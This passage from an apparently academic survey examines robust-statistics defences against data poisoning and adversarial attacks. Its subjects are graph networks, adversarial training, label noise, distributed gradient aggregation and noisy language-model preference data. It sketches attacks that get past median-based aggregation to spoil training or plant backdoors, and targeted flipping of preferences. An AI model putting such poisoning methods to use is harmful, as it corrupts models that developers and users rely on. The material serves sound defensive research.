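and they prove that no method can improve on this order in general. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear features of the data, k replaces d. With 100 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the second term is 1 in general but only 0.1 for a model with one such feature.

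To compute the worst case, the method first finds a rough centre z₀ with a trimmed mean. For each observation, the opponent then chooses the replacement point that maximises the loss minus two penalties, one for distance from the observation and one for distance from z₀. The method drops the share ε of observations for which this maximum is lowest and averages it over the rest. The maximum is usually low for an outlier, because every replacement is far from either the outlier or z₀. Outliers therefore tend to be dropped, whereas an ordinary worst-case method would give them extra weight.

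The main experiment fits a linear regression in ten dimensions, with every response shifted by 0.1 and a tenth of the examples corrupted by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the responses by −64. The new method gave a low excess loss when ε, its assumed fraction of corrupted examples, was at least the true value of 0.1. The corruption was designed so that the error of ordinary Wasserstein DRO would grow without bound as the multiplier grew, so the experiment confirms the theory but gives little evidence about typical data.

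In 2022, Bennouna and Van Parys proposed a different neighbourhood for decision-making. It uses a Prokhorov distance to account for corrupted data and a divergence between weights to account for errors from a small sample. Nietert and colleagues describe the approach as efficient to compute and statistically reliable, but note that Bennouna and Van Parys had not studied whether it was minimax optimal or how it performed under Huber contamination. Bennouna, Ryan Lucas and Van Parys extended this work to neural networks in 2023.

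### Timing, size and distance

A Lévy–Prokhorov ball limits how far apart two distributions can be without specifying which one is clean. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrate on one distribution and test on another. Their coverage guarantee holds when the calibration data are clean and the new inputs are contaminated. It also holds when the calibration scores are independent draws from a contaminated distribution and the new inputs are clean.

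When fitting a model, however, a developer who knows ε and r also needs to know whether the errors occur in the training data or in later inputs to tell how much harm to expect. In the two-class example, false examples making up a tenth of the training data raised the error of the classifier based on sample means from 2.3% to 97.7%. If the training data are clean and a tenth of the later inputs are false, the error can rise only to 12.3%.

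Choosing ε and r is also difficult, because a larger r always allows an equal or smaller ε. The table for the list of heights has an obvious step, but making that table requires the true list. Nietert and colleagues show that upper bounds on the unknown quantities are enough to give a guarantee for their DRO method, though looser bounds weaken it. To match the best guarantee efficiently, an analyst must know r and either ε or the spread of the clean data, at least to within a constant factor, and the corrupted data alone do not provide this information.

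The meaning of r also depends on the choice of distance. If heights are in centimetres and incomes in dollars, using a single r gives an error of one centimetre the same weight as an error of one dollar. In text, if the distance is the number of changed words, deleting "not" is as small a change as deleting "very". For a classifier, the analyst must also either define a distance between labels or count every wrong label towards ε.

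For images, the choice of distance can determine whether an error falls within r or counts towards ε. The changes that Koh and Liang made to training photographs fit within a tiny r when distance is measured in pixels. If it is measured in the network's internal representation, r must be much larger, or the altered photographs count towards ε.

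## Experiments that carried a method from one definition to the other, 2019 to 2026

One false link barely changes a citation network as a whole, but it is a gross error in the short list of neighbours of each paper it connects. Graphs were therefore a natural place to try estimators from robust statistics against attacks on a model's inputs. Other researchers did the reverse, using worst-case training to protect models from false training data.

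### A median inside a graph network

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, for example papers by topic. Each layer computes a new embedding, a list of numbers, for every node, usually as a weighted sum or mean of the current embeddings of the node and its neighbours. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) treat an added link as an extra observation in that mean, which a single outlier can shift by any amount.

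They replaced the mean with a "Soft Medoid". The medoid is the observation with the smallest total distance to the others, which makes it a kind of median for many dimensions. The Soft Medoid is an average in which observation x_i has a weight proportional to

exp(−(1/T) Σ_j ‖x_j − x_i‖).

A small T gives nearly the medoid and a large T nearly the mean. Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is 1/2 for every finite T. In the simplest case, c clean observations lie at one point and m false ones lie together at a distance D from it. Each false observation then has exp(−(c − m)D/T) times the weight of a clean one. If c is larger than m, both this relative weight and its product with D go to zero as D grows.

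The main test used certificates. A program classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a vote, which gives a guarantee (with high probability) that a certain number of added or deleted links cannot change the answer. On Cora ML, a citation network, the average numbers for correctly classified nodes were:

| Aggregation rule | Added links | Deleted links | Accuracy without attack |
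|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 50 | 0.25 | 5.41 | 82.3% |
| Median of each coordinate, with diffusion | 0.41 | 5.71 | 80.1% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 1, with diffusion | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3% |
| Medoid, with diffusion | 0.73 | 6.28 | 72.4% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 0.2, with diffusion | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |

Diffusion is a preparatory step that gives each node more neighbours. It did not help on its own, since the weighted sum with diffusion also scored 0.25 for added links.

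Every rule in the table except the weighted sum has a breakdown point of 1/2, yet at T = 50 the Soft Medoid does no better than the sum. Even the best rule is certified against less than one added link on average. Greater robustness to false links came with less robustness to changes in the nodes' own features. Geisler and colleagues also tried a high-dimensional filtering estimator, but it removed few of the false links, perhaps because a node has too few neighbours for a filter to work.

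### The second test, by attackers who knew the defence

Geisler and colleagues also attacked their networks directly, but they used changes designed to fool an ordinary network. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found that this was standard practice and that it made defences look more robust than they were. They sorted 49 published defences by type, picked seven before running any experiments, and designed an attack for each one with full knowledge of how it worked.

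One of the seven defences was the Soft Median, a successor to the Soft Medoid. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves that both have a breakdown point of 1/2. The network uses only a node's existing neighbours in its calculations, so its gradients don't show an attacker the effect of adding new links. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by including the distances to all nodes while searching for an attack, then tested the altered graph on the unmodified defence.

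They summarised robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed links. The new attacks lowered this score by an average of 40% across the defences compared with the standard attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network. The worst defence, which simplifies the graph before classifying it, fell below 24% accuracy on Cora ML when the attacker changed 2% of the links. The median-based network kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than its designers had reported.

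These results supersede the accuracies measured under borrowed attacks, but they do not invalidate the 2020 certificates, which cover every attack that changes no more than the stated number of links. They also do not directly test the original Soft Medoid.

### Why a breakdown point did not settle the accuracy

A breakdown point of 1/2 guarantees only that the error stays finite. For four identical clean observations and one false one, the Soft Medoid shifts by at most about 0.028T, which is 1.4 at T = 50 and 0.006 at T = 0.2. A finite shift can still change a classifier's answer by moving an embedding across the boundary between two classes, and that boundary may be much closer than 1.4.

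Attackers also do not need extreme values. Suppose a node and its three neighbours have the values −1.2, −0.9, −0.5 and 0.3, and the network predicts one class when the aggregate is negative and another when it is positive. The mean is −0.58 and the median −0.7. Adding a link to a node with the value 10 makes the mean positive but leaves the median negative, at −0.5. If the attacker can only link to nodes with the value 1, the mean and the median both turn positive at the third false link. The median then gives the wrong class with three false inputs out of seven, which is below its breakdown point of one half. Nodes in Cora ML have about four links on average, and three false links are a modest attack budget.

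Adding links was far more effective than deleting them in attacks on the ordinary network, as the certificates suggest. But Mujkanovic and colleagues found deletions disproportionately useful in adaptive attacks on the Soft Median. The Soft Median had made it harder to attack by adding links, whereas deleting links harms a median without creating any outlier for it to resist.

If false links shift a node's embedding slightly in the first layer, the node also passes that shift to all its neighbours in the second. Every input to a node can then be slightly wrong at once, so a breakdown point, which counts false inputs, gives no useful limit on the result.

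### Adversarial training on altered data

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, used adversarial training, a method built for attacks on finished models, against an attack on training data. Their attacker moves every training input by a small distance and leaves the labels correct. Deleting suspicious examples does not help, since all of them may have changed. The defender instead uses adversarial training on the altered data, and the resulting model is tested for ordinary accuracy on clean inputs.

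Write P for the clean distribution and P′ for the altered one. If P′ lies within W∞ distance r of P and the labels have not changed, then for every model θ

ordinary risk of θ under P ≤ adversarial risk of θ under P′ at radius r.

This follows from the equality between adversarial risk and the worst ordinary risk over a W∞ ball, because P lies in the ball of radius r around P′. Adversarial training on the altered data therefore minimises an upper bound on the ordinary risk under P. The bound holds only if the defender's radius is at least as large as the attacker's, and becomes loose if the defender's radius is much larger.

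The two-class example with 100 weak features (means of ±0.2) and one strong feature (mean ±1) shows how much this can matter. An attacker with a radius of 0.4 can reverse the sign of all the weak features' means in the training data. The best linear classifiers for each kind of training then have these errors on clean inputs:

| Training data and method | Error on clean inputs |
|---|---|
| Clean data, ordinary training | 1.3% |
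| Altered data, ordinary training | 91.0% |
| Altered data, adversarial training at r = 0.1 | 79.3% |
| Altered data, adversarial training at r = 0.4 | 15.9% |

At r = 0.4 the theorem guarantees an error of at most 27.4%. The classifier does better than that because adversarial training drops the weak features and relies on the strong one. Tao and colleagues describe the same mechanism. Training at r = 0.2 would have been enough here, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Using the defence on clean data would lower accuracy by 14.6 percentage points.

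In experiments on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and part of ImageNet, Tao and colleagues report that adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy lost to six different attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their graph study, partly because they worried that training around a poisoned graph might reinforce the poisoning.

The theorem does not protect against a few arbitrary points, because a single distant example requires an enormous W∞ radius, and Tao and colleagues define the distance so that a single changed label makes it infinite. Suppose that in the two-class problem the strong feature, multiplied by the label, equals −200 in 1% of the training examples, and the rest are clean. Its average is then 0.99 − 2 = −1.01. A defender who builds the robust classifier for r = 0.4 from sample averages still ignores the weak features, but uses the strong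 one with the wrong sign and misclassifies 84.1% of clean inputs.

### A Wasserstein penalty against poisoned records

An average distance allows a few long moves, so it might seem better suited to poisoning. Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, assumed Huber contamination, with training data drawn from (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q is the distribution of the false records. The Wasserstein distance between this mixture and P is at most

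ε × W(Q, P).

A ball of that radius around the training data, enlarged to allow for sampling error, contains P with high probability. Farokhi bounds the worst expected loss in the ball by the average training loss plus a penalty, much as Li and colleagues do for later shifts. The penalty is the radius times the maximum change in loss per unit of distance that a record moves.

The condition is that the radius must be large enough to reach the false records, so the defender must know how far away they lie as well as knowing that ε is 1%. If the defender fixes the radius in advance, the attacker can place the false records beyond it. A radius large enough to cover very distant records is useless in practice, as it was for the height mistyped as 1880 cm.

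Farokhi tested the penalty on 1,599 records of red wines, 506 Boston neighbourhoods and 48,842 census records. The attacks replaced some records' features with random noise, set wine scores to 10, or reversed the income label. The penalised models predicted clean test data better when a large enough share of the training data was false, but did worse on the wine data when none was. Farokhi did not search for the most damaging false records, so the experiments support the penalty only against moderate random errors, a much weaker threat than "poisoning" suggests. They compared stronger, weaker and absent penalties, but did not include trimming or Huber's loss.

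### Wrong labels and adversarial risk

Contaminated training data can also make a model vulnerable to perturbed inputs while its ordinary accuracy stays high. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, and still classify new inputs well. Researchers call this "benign overfitting". Amartya Sanyal and colleagues argued in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that such models have a high adversarial risk.

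A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model fits 10,000 training examples exactly, and a random 5% of the labels are wrong. If the line is divided into 100 intervals of length 0.01, each contains five wrong labels on average, and only about 0.7% contain none. The model gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled point, so an attacker who can move an input by up to r = 0.01 can reach a wrong answer from about 99% of inputs. The model's error on clean inputs can still be zero if it is wrong only at the mislabelled points.

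Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general version. Take any closed and bounded region C, and let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover it. If a random share ε of the labels is wrong and the number of training examples n satisfies

n ≥ 8N/(ε P(C)) × log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that fits the training data exactly has an adversarial risk of at least P(C)/4 at radius r. A ball with a wrong label in it is vulnerable throughout, because any two points in it lie within r of each other. Most of the proof goes into showing that enough of C lies in balls that are dense enough to contain a wrong label. This supersedes the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, which assumed that each ball contained only one class and a minimum share of the data.

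The theorem's constants are loose. In the example on the line, with δ = 5%, it needs about 133,000 examples and then guarantees only that the risk is at least 25%. In many dimensions, the number of balls needed for the covering is a far bigger obstacle. Covering all possible images of 784 pixels at r = 0.2 takes about 10^548 small cubes (Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate gives 10^784). Yet experiments on handwritten digits show the effect with 50,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels were enough to produce an adversarial error of about 80% at r = 0.004.

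The theorem therefore cannot explain the experiments, and Paleka and Sanyal show that no theorem this general could. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, they construct a classifier that fits 1.01^d noisy examples in d dimensions and has almost no adversarial risk. The examples lie so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong answer to a tiny region. Real training methods evidently do not find such classifiers, and Paleka and Sanyal conclude that the experimental results arise from which of the many perfect fits a method selects.

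Random label errors are nearly as harmful as errors an attacker chooses at the same rate, given slightly more data and a slightly larger radius. In experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less damage than random errors at the same rate.

The effect of fitting noisy labels on adversarial risk also depends on the training method. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial risk, if the perturbations are moderate. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that, without such training, fitting noise can make adversarial risk become very large even when the true function is robust. Paleka and Sanyal cite earlier experiments in which adversarially trained neural networks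 tended not to memorise wrong labels.

Noisy training labels can also lower ordinary test accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that random labels in CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on clean test images, and that widening the network lessened the harm. Developers who train on noisy labels therefore can't assume that test accuracy will be good, and even when it is, they should check adversarial risk separately.

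### Small shifts in many coordinates

In distributed training, many computers each calculate a gradient from their own data, and a server combines the results, usually by averaging. To guard against computers that are faulty or controlled by an attacker, researchers replaced the average with rules from robust statistics, such as medians and trimmed means. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that makes limited changes to many parameters at once. The attack got past all the defences of the time and could either spoil the training or plant a backdoor.

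The arithmetic of the coordinate-wise median suggests why. If a tenth of the gradients are false, they can move each coordinate's median by up to 0.14 standard deviations, even if they lie only slightly to one side of the middle. With 50 computers, the median typically errs by about 0.18 from honest variation alone, so the shift does not stand out. But over 100 steps, independent honest errors add up to only about 1.8, while a constant shift adds up to 14. This happens in each of perhaps millions of coordinates. Werner's attacker, who adjusts false responses after every epoch, defeats trimming in a similar way, with errors that accumulate.

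In 2021 Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi proved that attackers who coordinate across training steps can defeat defenses that only limit the harm in each step separately. In their remedy, each computer sends a running average of its gradients, and the server clips contributions that lie too far from its previous estimate. Averaging over time reduces the variation among honest computers' contributions, so attackers have less room to hide a constant shift.

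### Reversed preferences

Developers train language models on human preferences between pairs of answers, and some of those preferences are wrong. In 2024 Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan corrected the training loss for preferences that flip at random with a known probability ε. If ℓ is the loss on a pair as recorded and ℓ′ the loss with the preference reversed, they minimise

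[(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′] / (1 − 2ε),

whose expected value equals the loss on clean preferences. The correction depends on the flips being random. If an attacker reverses every preference on one topic, the model sees no correct preferences there, however small the overall share of false ones, and no reweighting by a single ε can restore them. The guarantee covers random contamination and says nothing about chosen contamination, the same gap that separates Farokhi's experiments from a real poisoning attack.

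### Methods and outcomes

| Method | Guarantee it came with | What the test changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Medoid in a graph network | Finite error per layer if fewer than half the inputs are false | Links, with certificates | More links certified, but under one added link on average |
| Soft Median in a graph network | The same | Links, with adaptive attacks | Some gain in some settings, smaller than first reported |
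| Adversarial training | Low loss when every input moves by at most r | All training inputs, slightly | Much of the lost accuracy recovered |
| Wasserstein penalty | Low loss within a given average distance | Some training records, at random | Better with many false records, worse on the wine data with none |
| Exact fit to noisy labels | Low error on clean inputs in some settings | Test inputs, slightly | High adversarial risk, unless the training prevents it |
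| Robust gradient aggregation | Limited harm in each step | Many parameters, slightly, at every step | The defences of 2019 failed |
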